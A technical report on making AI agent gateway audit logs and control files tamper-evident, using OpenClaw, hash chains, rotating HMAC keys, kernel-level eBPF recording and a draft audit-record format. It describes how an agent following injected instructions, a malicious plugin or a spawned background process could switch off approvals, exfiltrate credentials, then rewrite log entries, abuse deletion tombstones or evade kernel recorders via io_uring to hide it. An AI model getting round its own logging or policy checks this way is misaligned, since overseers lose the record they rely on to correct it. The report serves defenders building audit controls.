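# Tamper-evident audit logs and control-file integrity for AI agent gateways

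## What an agent gateway obeys, what it records and who might alter either

An AI agent gateway is a program that passes messages and tool calls between a language model and the outside world, applies a policy to them and records them. A language model only produces text. When that text contains a request to read a file or send an email, the gateway recognises the request, decides whether to allow it and, if so, carries it out and returns the result. An AI agent is the model together with the tools that the gateway lets it use.

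Trusting an agent gateway means trusting two sets of data on disk, its control files and its audit log. The control files (policy settings, approval lists, instructions, start-up scripts and memory) determine what the agent may do or how it behaves, so anyone who can change them can widen the agent's powers. The audit log records, in order, what the agent requested, what the gateway allowed and what then happened, so anyone who can change it can hide how the agent used those powers. Administrators have faced both problems on ordinary servers for decades, but agents complicate them because the agent often has a command line on the machine that holds its rules and its record.

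### One request, from message to reply

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is a convenient example because its developers document its internals in detail. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes it as a gateway process that runs in the background on the user's machine or a rented server, connects to the user's messaging apps and routes every incoming message through a language model.

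Suppose the owner sends the gateway a Telegram message asking it to summarize a web page and save the summary to a file. The gateway checks that it may accept messages from this sender, then follows the sequence in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. It finds the session (the running conversation) that the message belongs to and queues the request there, so that two requests in one session never overlap. Next it assembles the prompt from OpenClaw's base text, descriptions of the installed skills (folders of instructions and code for particular jobs) and a few text files that the owner edits. It sends all this to the model, which usually runs on a provider's servers.

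The model's output contains a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, in this case "fetch" and an address. Before the tool runs, the gateway passes the call to any plugin that has registered a hook, a piece of code that runs at a fixed point in the process. If any plugin blocks the call, the tool does not run, and a lower-priority plugin cannot override the block. Otherwise, the gateway runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The model then makes a second call, to write the file, and the loop repeats. When the model has no more calls to make, the gateway sends the final text back over Telegram. During the run, the gateway saves the conversation, including tool results, in a transcript. It also writes short entries to a separate audit ledger when the run and each tool call start and end.

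### The personal gateway and the organisational proxy

OpenClaw is a self-hosted personal gateway. By default, it keeps nearly everything it depends on, including its settings file, credentials, session transcripts and ledger, under `~/.openclaw` in the home folder of the account that runs it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports use by a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, and rules out sharing a gateway among people who might attack each other.

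An organisational proxy, by contrast, is a network service between many agents and many tools, typically run by an IT department. Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for tool requests and answers, and the proxy forwards, refuses and logs those requests. According to its documentation, one small software package for such a gateway, pkg.go.dev's *auditlog* (2026), takes stored rows about MCP requests and works out an outcome for each from the HTTP status code and the error text. An explicit denial or a timeout takes precedence over a generic error.

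The proxy's log is much safer from the agent than a personal gateway's, because the agent has no ordinary way to write to the proxy's disk. But the proxy can log only the traffic that goes through it, and a shell command that the agent runs on its own machine may never use the network. A personal gateway starts that command itself and can record it, but the command can then overwrite the log file.

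### Control files

The main kinds of control file in OpenClaw are these.

| Kind | In OpenClaw | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Policy settings | `openclaw.json` | Which tools the agent has, whether they run in a sandbox, who can reach the gateway |
| Approval list | Exec approvals | Which shell commands run without a person's consent |
| Sender lists | Pairing allowlists under `credentials/` | Whose direct messages the agent acts on |
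| Instruction files | `AGENTS.md`, `SOUL.md`, `USER.md` and others | How the model understands its job, its limits and its owner |
| Memory | `MEMORY.md` | What the model carries from one session to the next |
| Hooks and plugins | `HOOK.md` scripts, plugin packages | What extra code runs on gateway events or inside the gateway process |
| Skills | Folders with a `SKILL.md` | What further procedures the model can follow |
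| Scheduled jobs | `cron` entries | What the agent does later, with nobody present |

The gateway's code enforces settings and approvals. Instruction and memory files are only text, which OpenClaw inserts into the prompt on the first turn of a new session. The model usually follows them, but nothing compels it to. The developers call such prompt guidance "soft guidance only" and rely on tool policy, approvals and sandboxing for enforcement. An attacker may still prefer to alter these text files, because a new line in `MEMORY.md` changes no permission, looks like something the agent might have written itself, and comes back in later sessions. Some changes also take effect sooner than others. An edited skill can take effect on the agent's next turn, whereas a plugin change requires a gateway restart.

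A control file may also be a database. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, written for version 2026.6.9, places the approval list in a JSON text file that anyone can open and read. Newer documentation places the approvals in OpenClaw's SQLite database. According to OpenClaw's *Database layout*, a single file, `openclaw.sqlite`, holds shared configuration, approvals, plugin state and the audit ledger. This file changes in ordinary use, so the simplest check, comparing it with yesterday's copy, no longer shows the operator whether someone has tampered with it.

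### Records

Up to four kinds of record can exist for the same action, and different parties hold them.

The gateway's decision log is the one people usually mean by "audit log". OpenClaw's ledger covers eight kinds of event, listed in OpenClaw's *Audit records*, from the start of a run to the final delivery of a message. By default it records events about runs and tool calls but not messages. Each entry has a sequence number, a time, an actor, an action and a status, but never any content, so the ledger can show that the agent used the shell tool at 10:00:15 but not what it typed. Queries return nothing older than 30 days. OpenClaw's *Audit history* describes the ledger as best-effort and warns that "Absence of a row proves nothing."

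The session transcript has the content that the ledger omits. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* calls the transcript append-only, but that describes only how the gateway uses the table. Another program with write access to the database file can update or delete rows. The gateway also rebuilds the model's context from the transcript for later turns, so a false entry can mislead the agent as well as the investigator.

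The operating system can supply a third record. Linux, for example, can log process starts, file accesses and network connections by any program if an administrator has enabled this. The log can include a background process that the gateway doesn't track, but it doesn't contain the conversation, so a reader can't tell from it why the process ran.

The last record is the model provider's log, which is kept on machines that neither the agent nor the operator can write to. It can hold the prompts the gateway sent and the text the model returned, including every tool call the model generated, but not whether the gateway carried out those calls. Providers differ in how much they keep, how long they keep it and who may see it. Operators can get part of the same benefit by copying transcripts elsewhere as they grow. Anthropic's *Session storage* documents an adapter that mirrors agent transcripts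 to an outside database or object store, and lists compliance and audit among the reasons for using it.

### Who might alter them

Constellation Network's *Your Agent Ran All Night. Do You Know What It Did?* announces the company's own logging plugin for OpenClaw and lists what could rewrite a log: "a compromised skill, a hijacked tool call, a bug, or you". The list is fair, although a vendor has reason to make it sound alarming. If anything, it should also include ordinary intruders.

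One possible attacker is an intruder who gets onto the machine with a stolen password or through a software flaw and then wants to leave no trace. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) rates this threat medium and the theft of plain-text credentials critical. An intruder with the gateway's account can alter the gateway's files, and one with the administrator's account can also alter the operating system's local records.

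An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the machine, by placing text that reads as an instruction where the model will encounter it. OpenClaw's developers point out that the attacker doesn't need to be able to message the agent, because the text can arrive in a web page, an email or an attachment. If the model follows the text, the agent uses its own legitimate tools to alter the control files or logs.

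A malicious plugin is in a stronger position because OpenClaw plugins run inside the gateway process and can do whatever the gateway can. Huang observed in February 2026 that installing one required no signature check. One documented hook, presumably meant for trimming or redaction, lets a plugin change a tool's result just before the gateway saves it to the transcript. A malicious plugin could use this hook to falsify the entry before it is saved, and checking the log against itself later would not reveal the change.

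Some alterations are not malicious but damage the evidence just as much. An agent told to free disk space may delete old logs, and one told to get a failing command working may loosen the setting that blocked it.

The operator, who holds every password and key on the machine, could also alter the log, and may have a motive to do so if it could be used against them, for example in a dispute with a customer. A method that depends only on secrets the operator holds cannot prove that they left the log unaltered.

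Most of these parties would gain access through the user account. On Linux and macOS, every process runs under an account, normally inherited from the program that started it, and the system compares that account with a file's owner and permissions before granting access. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends permissions that let only the owner's account read and write the state directory. This is sound advice on a shared computer, but it doesn't restrict the agent, because a shell command that the gateway starts runs as the owner. Disk encryption doesn't restrict the agent either, because the disk must be unlocked while the gateway is running.

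OpenClaw's defaults allow this, because it runs commands on the host without approval prompts unless the operator tightens the setting, and sandboxing is opt-in. The gateway's tool for editing its own configuration is designed to refuse changes to the approval settings, but an agent with an unrestricted shell can bypass the tool and edit the file directly. Operators can prevent this by using a sandbox that cannot reach the state directory, or by running tools under a separate account without write access to that directory.

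The developers state that anyone who can modify `~/.openclaw` counts as a trusted operator. This is a reasonable rule for deciding which bug reports to accept, but it leaves out the danger that an agent acting on injected instructions can use the operator's powers in ways the operator didn't intend.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Three cryptographic tools recur in every scheme for detecting alteration. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length; SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits. If one character of the data changes, the value changes unpredictably, and a sound hash function makes it infeasible to find other data with the same value. Anyone can compute a hash, however, and that is its weakness. OpenClaw names the archive files of old transcripts by SHA-256 hash and keeps a hash in the database as well, which is good protection against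 a failing disk. Someone who can write to both places can replace the transcript, compute the new hash and update the name and the database to match. Huang's first remedy for log tampering, integrity checksums, would fail in just this way if the checksums sat beside the log. (Huang also proposes write-once storage, copies on a remote machine and signed entries.)

A message authentication code is computed from the data and a secret key, so an intruder without the key cannot forge one. HMAC, the usual construction, builds the code out of a hash function. Checking a code requires the same key, though, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. OpenClaw's audit documentation mentions HMAC, but the gateway uses it to replace account and conversation identifiers with pseudonyms, not to make the log tamper-evident. The key is stored in the same database as the log entries.

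A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. According to the readme of AIR, an agent-logging project on pkg.go.dev, its signatures "prove who signed and when". A signature proves who signed as long as the private key stays private, but it can't prove when on its own, because the signer can write any time into the data before signing it.

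None of the three stops anybody from changing a file. Almost everything on offer for agent logs is tamper-evident, which means that a later check can detect a change, much as a broken seal shows that a medicine bottle has been opened. A tamper-proof record would be one that nobody can alter. Tamper evidence works only if somebody makes the check and the tamperer can't reach the key or the reference value.

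### An example in eight events

This report uses a small invented incident to compare methods on the same facts. In it, a personal gateway runs under the same account as its agent, keeps its policy in one file and its log in another, and writes one log entry for each session event.

| Entry | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | Message received |
| 2 | 10:00:04 | Web page fetched |
| 3 | 10:00:09 | File read |
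| 4 | 10:00:15 | Approved command run |
| 5 | 10:00:31 | Second command run; it also rewrites the policy file to switch approvals off |
| 6 | 10:00:40 | Credentials read |
| 7 | 10:00:52 | Upload to an outside address |
| 8 | 10:01:10 | Session closed |

The second command also starts a background process that keeps running after the command has finished. At 10:01:00 this process rewrites log entries 5 to 7 so that they falsely describe something harmless. At 10:01:05 it restores the original policy file. Neither change is a tool call, so neither passes through the gateway. At 10:01:10 the gateway closes the session and writes entry 8, which is accurate.

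Several causes fit the facts. The web page at 10:00:04 may have carried an injected instruction, a bad skill may have supplied the second command, or an intruder may have been using the agent's account. Someone who inspects the machine at 10:02 finds eight log entries in the right order and a policy file with the same contents as before the session, although approvals were off for 34 seconds. The process overwrote the three entries when they were 29, 20 and 8 seconds old, so any protection had to reach the originals within those times to save them.

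## What an agent's audit record must contain, and what it can miss

An unaltered log is of little use if its entries omit what an investigator needs to know. An investigator looking into event 5 of the example, the second command, which ran at 10:00:31, would ask what the model had read by then, what it proposed to do, which rule the gateway applied and whether a person approved. They would also ask what ran, what changed as a result and on whose authority the agent was acting. An entry with only a time, a tool name and the word "success" contains almost none of this information.

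### From questions to fields

Authority is the hardest of these things to record, because several parties share it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five: the human user, the operator who configures the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts and the tool that performs the action. Authority should pass from each party to the next without increasing. The review traces the flow of information separately, because text can influence an action even when its author has no authority. For example, an owner who authorises an agent to read an inbox does not give any authority to the strangers who wrote the messages in it.

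Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, describes a case on shared scientific computers. A user asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A. The job's log contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them into the files of project B, to which the user also belongs. The operating system and the job scheduler may record only permitted activity by that user. Li calls this a hijacked authorized agent, and argues that nobody can reconstruct the intended task afterwards unless the agent or its runtime recorded it and linked it to the later actions. This is a position paper without measurements, but the argument hardly needs them, since the account name is the same whether the user or the planted text prompted the action.

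A record of event 5 that answered all the investigator's questions might look like this. The identifiers and shortened hashes are fictitious.

| Question | Field | Entry 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which event is this? | Entry number, session, start and end | 5, session 118, 10:00:31.0 to 10:00:31.6 |
| On whose authority? | Requester, agent, system account | Owner, over Telegram; main agent, no sub-agent; account `owner` |
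| For what task? | Link to the request | Message in entry 1 |
| What had the model seen? | Sources in its context | Instruction files; message (entry 1); web page, untrusted (entry 2); file (entry 3); command output (entry 4) |
| What did it propose? | Model version, tool, exact arguments | Model version; shell; `sh cleanup.sh` |
| Which rule applied? | Policy version and matching rule | Policy `9c1e…`; approval-list item 14 |
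| Who approved? | Approver, time, scope | Owner, in advance, for every run of this command; nobody at 10:00:31 |
| What ran? | Hash of the script, process number, exit status | `e07a…`; process 4127; 0 |
| What changed? | Hashes of control files before and after | Policy `9c1e…` before, `47b0…` after |
| Who wrote this entry? | Recorder and its version | Gateway, version number |

Several of these fields are there because a simpler one would mislead. The command text only names a script, which someone can replace or delete afterward, so the record needs a hash of the script as it ran. "Approved" can mean that a person read the command and agreed to it, or that a rule from months ago matched it. The list of sources is the only lead to a possible prompt injection. It doesn't prove that the web page caused the command, but it narrows down what the investigator has to read.

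The two policy hashes would expose event 5 because they differ, which means that the command, or something running at the same time, changed the agent's rules. If this entry survived and entry 8 also included a hash of the policy file, entry 8 would have the original value, `9c1e…`, because the background process had restored the file by then. An investigator comparing the two entries would see that somebody had restored the old policy and that no entry accounted for it.

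Some operators also record the model's reasoning. Uber's monitoring system for its agents captures data including prompts, reasoning traces, tool calls and execution context, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. A reasoning trace can help an investigator find the sentence that misled the model. But the model writes the trace itself, and a model following planted instructions may give a harmless-sounding reason for a harmful command.

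### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Gateways write their audit records in different formats, which makes it hard to compare records from two gateways or to build one tool that checks both. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. Version 01, dated 19 August 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

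Every record in the format has twelve mandatory fields. Six identify the record and its source: a record ID, a time, the agent's ID and software version, a session ID, and a "trust level" from L0 to L4 for how far the agent's identity has been verified. Four describe the action: its type, details, outcome and phase (whether the gateway wrote the record before, during or after the action). The last two contain the preceding record's ID and hash, which link the records into a chain.

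The draft sorts actions into seven types, each with its own required details.

| Type | When the recorder writes it | Required details |
|---|---|---|
| `tool_call` | The agent calls a tool | Tool name, hash of the parameters |
| `tool_response` | The tool replies | Tool name, hash of the reply, ID of the call |
| `decision` | The agent makes a choice, such as approving or rejecting | Kind of decision |
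| `delegation` | The agent hands work to another agent | The other agent's ID and trust level, hash of the task |
| `escalation` | The agent refers a matter to a person or a higher system | Reason, recipient |
| `error` | Something fails | Code, readable message, category, whether the agent can continue |
| `lifecycle` | A session starts or ends, or a setting or key changes | Kind of event |

The phase field is the main addition since the first version, which Sharif submitted in March 2026. If a gateway writes to its log only after each action, the log can show what happened but not that any check came first. Version 01 therefore requires a record before the event whenever the decision is to deny or to escalate to a human. For systems the EU classes as high-risk, it also requires a record before any action that changes outside state, moves money or delegates work. Each such action then has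 two records, one for the authorisation and one for the result. Event 5 changed a configuration, so it would have had both records under this rule.

Sharif claims too much for this field, however. A record marked "pre-execution" is supposed to prove that the authorisation came first, but the recorder supplies the mark, and one that is badly written or designed to deceive can add it later. The draft's worked example, a £500 payment logged in six records, contains such an error. The second record, for a call to a sanctions-screening tool, is marked "pre-execution" but includes the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the call finished. An optional timestamp from an outside authority would be better evidence, because it shows that the record existed by a given moment, which an investigator could compare with the tool server's own records. Sharif estimates that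 the timestamp adds 50 to 200 milliseconds per record and recommends it only from trust level L3.

Signatures are optional too. At the two lowest trust levels, the agent may write its own records. From L2 upwards, the draft recommends but does not require that an independent component, such as a gateway, write the records and sign them with its own key. This is the right arrangement, because the agent's own signature proves little if the agent is under suspicion. But the draft's verification procedure checks every signature against the agent's public key, so anyone following it exactly would reject the records that an independent component had signed.

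Of the investigator's questions, the format best covers those about what the agent called and in what order. It has optional fields for the hash of the model's input and for the policy that governed a decision. It has a field for a person who intervened in or overrode an action, but none for the person who made the original request or for someone who simply approved an action. No required field of a tool call covers the call's effects. The draft recommends recording a hash of the agent's configuration at the start of a session, but that hash would miss the policy change that event 5 made halfway through and the background process reversed before the end.

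The draft is not a standard. The IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual submission by Sharif with no publication stream, and the "Standards Track" label in its header reflects the author's intention. Version 01 expires on 19 February 2027, and IETF rules allow others to cite it only as work in progress. One mandatory field, the trust level, depends on a separate draft by the same author. Implementers can still start from the list of fields and add the requester, the approver and the control-file hashes.

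### Actions that leave no entry

Completeness means that every action reached the log. It is separate from integrity, because an unaltered log can still omit an action. In the example, the background process overwrote three entries and restored the policy file without making a tool call. Perfect tamper protection would have preserved the three entries, but it would not have logged the overwriting or the restoration.

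Actions can also go unlogged in more ordinary ways. One tool call may start a script that runs a hundred further programs, but the gateway logs only the one call. An agent behind an organisational proxy may bypass it by contacting a service directly with a key it found on disk. The gateway may crash after running a command and before writing the result. A gap in the log's sequence numbers suggests that someone deleted an entry, but these omissions leave no gap because the gateway assigns a number only when it writes an entry.

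Writing a record before each action narrows the problem, provided the gateway also refuses to run a tool when it cannot write that record. A crash then leaves an authorisation with no result, which shows the investigator where to look. Sharif requires an error record to mark the gap when an agent resumes after a crash, and recommends that monitoring systems find abandoned sessions and add a closing record to them.

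Sharif also states that with an independent recorder "the agent cannot suppress or alter its own audit trail". This holds, at most, for actions that pass through the recorder. An agent with a shell may be able to act outside the recorder's coverage, and the audit trail would not include those actions.

To find an action that never reached the gateway's log, an investigator has to compare that log with a record from another source. A tool call that appears in the model provider's log but not in the gateway's needs an explanation. The provider's log doesn't show the individual steps of the background process, however, because the model never requested them, so the investigator needs the operating system's records for those.

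### Recording from the kernel

Programs go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start a process or open a file. A recorder in the kernel can therefore catch actions that bypass the gateway. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) built one for Linux with eBPF, which lets a privileged user load small programs into the kernel. The kernel checks each program, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs.

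The operator designates the agent's process as a root, and Agent-Warden gives it a mark. The mark then spreads by four rules:

- A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
- When a marked process writes to a file, the file receives the mark and keeps it if someone renames the file.
- When an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process receives the mark.
- When a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark, even if no data passed between them.

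Only operations that succeed count. Each one produces a small record naming the process and the file or other process involved, and a program outside the kernel assembles these records into a graph. The paper also states the rules as an equation. Let τ be a row of zeros and ones, with one place for each process or file and a 1 for each marked one, and let C be a table whose single 1 shows the source and destination of the current event. Then

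τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t)),

where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of times and plus, and ∨ is "or" applied place by place. Because the old τ is always part of the new one, an event can add marks but never remove them.

Cui and colleagues tested the third rule, the unusual one, with a script that an agent started. The script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A monitoring script that the agent had not started later read the file and wrote to its own log. On the same task, they ran Langfuse, a tool that records model calls and tool calls from inside an application. Its trace covered only the agent's own steps, because nothing in the renamed file linked the monitoring script to the agent. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs for each combination of two machines and two ways of storing the marks. The researchers wrote the task and knew the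 right answer in advance, so the result confirms that the rules work as designed, but it doesn't show what share of a real agent's actions Agent-Warden would catch.

Cui and colleagues measured a small slowdown when they timed a thousand rapid cycles of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files, over 90 rounds. On a desktop AMD processor, the slowdown averaged 0.2% with one storage method and 1.1% with the other. The 0.2% figure has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from zero. On a slower ARM machine, the slowdown was 3.5% with both methods. The paper doesn't report whether any events went missing under load, which would matter as much as speed for an audit log.

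On the example machine, the background process would inherit the mark from the command that started it. Its writes to the log at 10:01:00 and to the policy file at 10:01:05 should both appear in the graph, and an investigator would learn from the process numbers that a process other than the gateway had written to the gateway's log. The mark alone would not reveal this, because if the gateway is the root, its ordinary entries have already marked the log file. The graph records reads and writes but not their content, so it would not contain the words that the process overwrote.

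The tool also misses some activity, which an attacker could exploit. It does not cover memory-mapped files, which a program edits as if they were part of its own memory, or `io_uring`, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing in the background. If a background process altered the log by either route, the tool would miss the change. It does not cover network connections either, so it would miss the upload at 10:00:52, though the ordinary Linux audit system can record connections. The marks on files are held in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts, and sometimes when memory runs short. The tool relies on a trustworthy kernel, and an intruder with administrator rights could switch the recorder off. The operator must store the recorder's output where the agent's account cannot write.

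Even a complete list of system events would not explain why they happened. A process opening a credentials file at 10:00:40 looks the same whether it belongs to a backup the owner wanted or to a theft. Li describes the same limit in several controls. A login identifies the user, but does not show whether an action came from the user's request or from injected text. File permissions show that the account may open a file, but not that the file is relevant to the current task. A log of the agent's own actions shows what the agent chose to do, but not why.

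Another eBPF tool, AgentSight, tries to supply the missing half. As Cui and colleagues describe it, it captures the decrypted traffic between the agent and its model, matches it with system events by process ancestry, timing and arguments, and has a language model interpret the result. An operator who controls the gateway can avoid some of this guesswork by writing the process number into each entry, as in the record of event 5. An investigator can then trace a system event to the tool call that led to it, and from there to the request and the texts in the model's context.

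### Full records as a target

These are reasons to record as much as possible, and storage is rarely an obstacle. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day needs 10 to 20 megabytes a day to store them, or at most about 7 gigabytes a year. Full transcripts take more space, but the main problem is that they copy any sensitive data the agent reads, such as a password in a configuration file or a customer's letter.

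Warp, a company whose software lets programmers direct AI agents, learned on 23 October 2026 of an attack on such records, carried out through one of its vendors. *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a report by the news site BleepingComputer, describes the exposed data as agents' decision logs and usage telemetry. Zach Lloyd, who founded and runs Warp, thought the attack might have affected about 1% of its users. Warp claims at least 800,000 users, from which *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой* (Antipov, 2026) calculates that about 8,000 people would be affected. Warp did not name the vendor or say whether the logs held source code, prompts or credentials, which affected users most need to know.

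Warp states in its privacy documentation that it always applies secret redaction to AI interactions. But a user who had turned telemetry off could still have had records on the company's systems. In its enterprise documentation, Warp treats the storage of conversations and agent run history separately from telemetry, and Antipov points out that turning off telemetry does not automatically delete all logs.

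A breach at another coding platform, OpenCode, became public the same week and exposed users' stored keys for outside AI providers. According to Bot Mutiny, it affected about 1.4% of users, some of whom faced unauthorised charges of up to $1,700.

The Warp breach also shows a risk in the usual advice to copy logs off the machine. A copy held by a vendor is out of reach of the agent and of anyone who has taken over its account, but it is one more place the contents can leak from. An operator can keep the benefit and avoid most of the risk by sending only what a later check needs, such as hashes or encrypted text.

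### Redaction, hashes and deletion

Redaction removes secrets before the gateway writes the record. The software typically searches for strings that look like known types of key or password and replaces them with a placeholder. It will miss a password written into an ordinary sentence. Redaction can also remove evidence. If the gateway blanks out everything the agent read at event 6, the investigator cannot tell which credentials leaked and has to replace them all. A better placeholder is a short code that the gateway computes from the secret with HMAC, using a key the agent cannot read. The same secret always produces the same code, so an investigator who has the key can compute the codes for the owner's credentials and see which match. With either placeholder, the gateway has to redact the entry before hashing it, because any later change looks like tampering.

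Sharif's draft goes further and bars raw inputs and outputs from the audit record. The record has only their hashes, and an operator who needs the content must keep it in a separate system with its own access controls. A hash can confirm that a copy of the command from event 5 is genuine, but if no copy survives, an investigator can learn almost nothing from the hash. However, the draft also requires a readable message in every error record and allows a free-text reason when a human steps in, and either can repeat what the hashes were meant to hide.

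A plain hash also gives short or predictable content little protection, because an attacker can hash every likely value and look for a match. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, for example, and a computer can hash them all quickly. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a content hash to recover the data, but this attack doesn't require reversing it. Mixing a secret key or a long random value into the hash prevents the attack. The draft uses neither, although elsewhere it tells operators to treat hashed personal data as personal data when somebody asks for its erasure.

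Such requests conflict with a chained log because deleting an old entry breaks the chain. Sharif proposes that the operator destroy the entry's content but leave a "tombstone", a stub with the original ID, time and links, the reason for the deletion and the hash of the original entry. If the next entry doesn't match the stub, a checker compares it with the stored hash instead, and accepts the break if the two match.

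An attacker can use the same tombstone procedure to remove an entry's content. Entry 6 already contains the hash of entry 5, so anyone who can read the log can copy it. The background process could have replaced entry 5 with a tombstone citing a privacy request, and the links would still have passed the check. The draft keeps the original signature in the tombstone, but nobody can verify it because the content it covers no longer exists. A safe version would need a fresh signature on each tombstone from someone the agent cannot impersonate.

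An operator can delete an entry's content without breaking the link by destroying its encryption key. The gateway encrypts the content of each entry with a separate random key, stores the encrypted text and puts the hash of that text in the log. It keeps the keys elsewhere. Once the operator destroys a key, nobody can read the content, but the encrypted text and its hash are unchanged, so every check still passes.

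Destroying a key does not erase the text if a forgotten backup of the key survives, or if an unencrypted copy of the text remains in a transcript or at the model provider. Names and times outside the encrypted part also remain readable. If one key covers a whole session, the operator cannot erase one person's message without losing the rest. Anyone who can destroy keys can also destroy evidence, so in the example the keys would have to be out of reach of the agent's account. Otherwise, the background process could have made entries 5 to 7 unreadable without changing the log. A sensible operator would require a second person to approve each key's destruction and would log it.

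### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. A personal assistant that summarises web pages is not normally high-risk, but the same gateway could be if a company used it to screen job applicants.

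Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 19 requires providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. Sharif's compliance checklist presents the biometric list as a general requirement and puts the retention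 period under Article 12, so an operator should work from the Act itself.

None of the three articles requires hashes, signatures or any other cryptographic protection for the logs. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use or performance, but it leaves the choice of method open.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Sharif's August 2026 draft gives the original date and doesn't mention the proposal. An operator should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, not from summaries of the 2024 version.

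The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the standards agency NIST, raised the problem of tampering more directly in a February 2026 concept paper on identity and authorization for AI agents. The center asked for comments on how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and on how to tie those actions to a human's authorization. The paper imposed no requirements.

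## Linking log entries with hashes and changing keys

A hash chain is the most common way to make a log tamper-evident. For each entry, the gateway computes a hash from the content of that entry and the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, "entry i" is everything in the i-th entry, including its number and time, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, often all zeros. Because h(5) depends on h(4), which depends on h(3), every hash depends on all the entries up to that point. auditchain, a Python package for audit logging, uses this formula with SHA-256. Applied to the eight events, with invented and shortened hashes, it gives this log:

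| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message received | `0000` | `8d2f` |
| 2 | Web page fetched | `8d2f` | `13b9` |
| 3 | File read | `13b9` | `f640` |
| 4 | Approved command run | `f640` | `2ac7` |
| 5 | Second command run | `2ac7` | `91e3` |
| 6 | Credentials read | `91e3` | `5b0d` |
| 7 | Upload | `5b0d` | `c478` |
| 8 | Session closed | `c478` | `06fa` |

To check a finished log for tampering, a program starts from h(0) and works forward. At each entry, it checks that the entry's number is one higher than the last, that its stored previous hash matches the hash of the entry before it, and that recomputing its own hash gives the same result.

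| Change | What fails |
|---|---|
| Edit entry 5 | Its recomputed hash is no longer `91e3` |
| Edit entry 5 and store its new hash | Entry 6 still contains `91e3` as the previous hash |
| Delete entry 5 | The numbers jump from 4 to 6, and entry 6 contains `91e3` where the entry before it has `2ac7` |
| Move entry 6 in front of entry 5 | The numbers are out of order, and entry 6 contains `91e3` but now follows `2ac7` |

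Renumbering the entries after a deletion doesn't help the attacker, because the number is part of what the gateway hashed.

### What a plain chain misses

All these changes are detected because some later entry still contains a hash from the original. An attacker can avoid detection by deleting entries from the end of the log, so that no such entry remains. In the example, the log has only seven entries when the background process reaches it at 10:01:00. If the process deletes entries 5 to 7, the remaining four form a valid chain. The developers of awdit, another Python package, regard this weakness as the usual mistake in logs of this kind. Their software keeps the latest hash in a separate file, which a shortened log won't match. This catches a careless deletion but doesn't stop a process that can write to both files.

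An attacker with write access can also recompute the chain, according to the documentation of Sasana, an audit tool. The background process writes its false version of entry 5, computes a new h(5) from the unchanged h(4), and then recomputes h(6) and h(7). That takes three hash computations. A laptop could recompute the hashes for a million entries in a few seconds.

If the gateway holds the last hash in memory, it writes the original `c478` into entry 8 at 10:01:10, and the check fails there. If it reads the last hash from the file, it links entry 8 to the forged entry 7, and the whole log passes. waxseal, a 2026 audit-log package for AI agents, reads from the file because when several processes write to one log, two of them could otherwise link to the same entry and split the chain. To prevent this, waxseal locks the log, reads its last entry and appends the new one in a single step. With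 either design, an attacker could wait for entry 8 and rewrite that too.

A plain local chain therefore detects disk faults, accidental deletions and partial edits, but not changes by an adversary who can write the whole file. It is still useful because the last hash depends on the entire log, so a copy of that short hash on another machine would expose both attacks.

### Replacing the key after every entry

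One remedy is to use auditchain's optional secret key. With the key, auditchain computes each hash using HMAC, so nobody without the key can recompute the chain. But the gateway needs the key for every new entry, so the key is on the machine. The background process in the example can read it because it runs under the gateway's account.

Two pairs of cryptographers worked out an answer in the late 1990s. Bellare and Yee (2001), whose paper goes back to 1998, and Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, accept that an intruder will eventually get the key and make sure that it is useless for earlier entries. In the form that waxseal uses, the scheme works as follows:

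1. The operator generates a random key K(1), gives it to the gateway and keeps a copy off-host for whoever will check the log.
2. The gateway writes entry i and stores a seal with it, s(i) = HMAC(K(i), h(i)).
3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, K(i+1) = H(K(i)).
4. It erases K(i).

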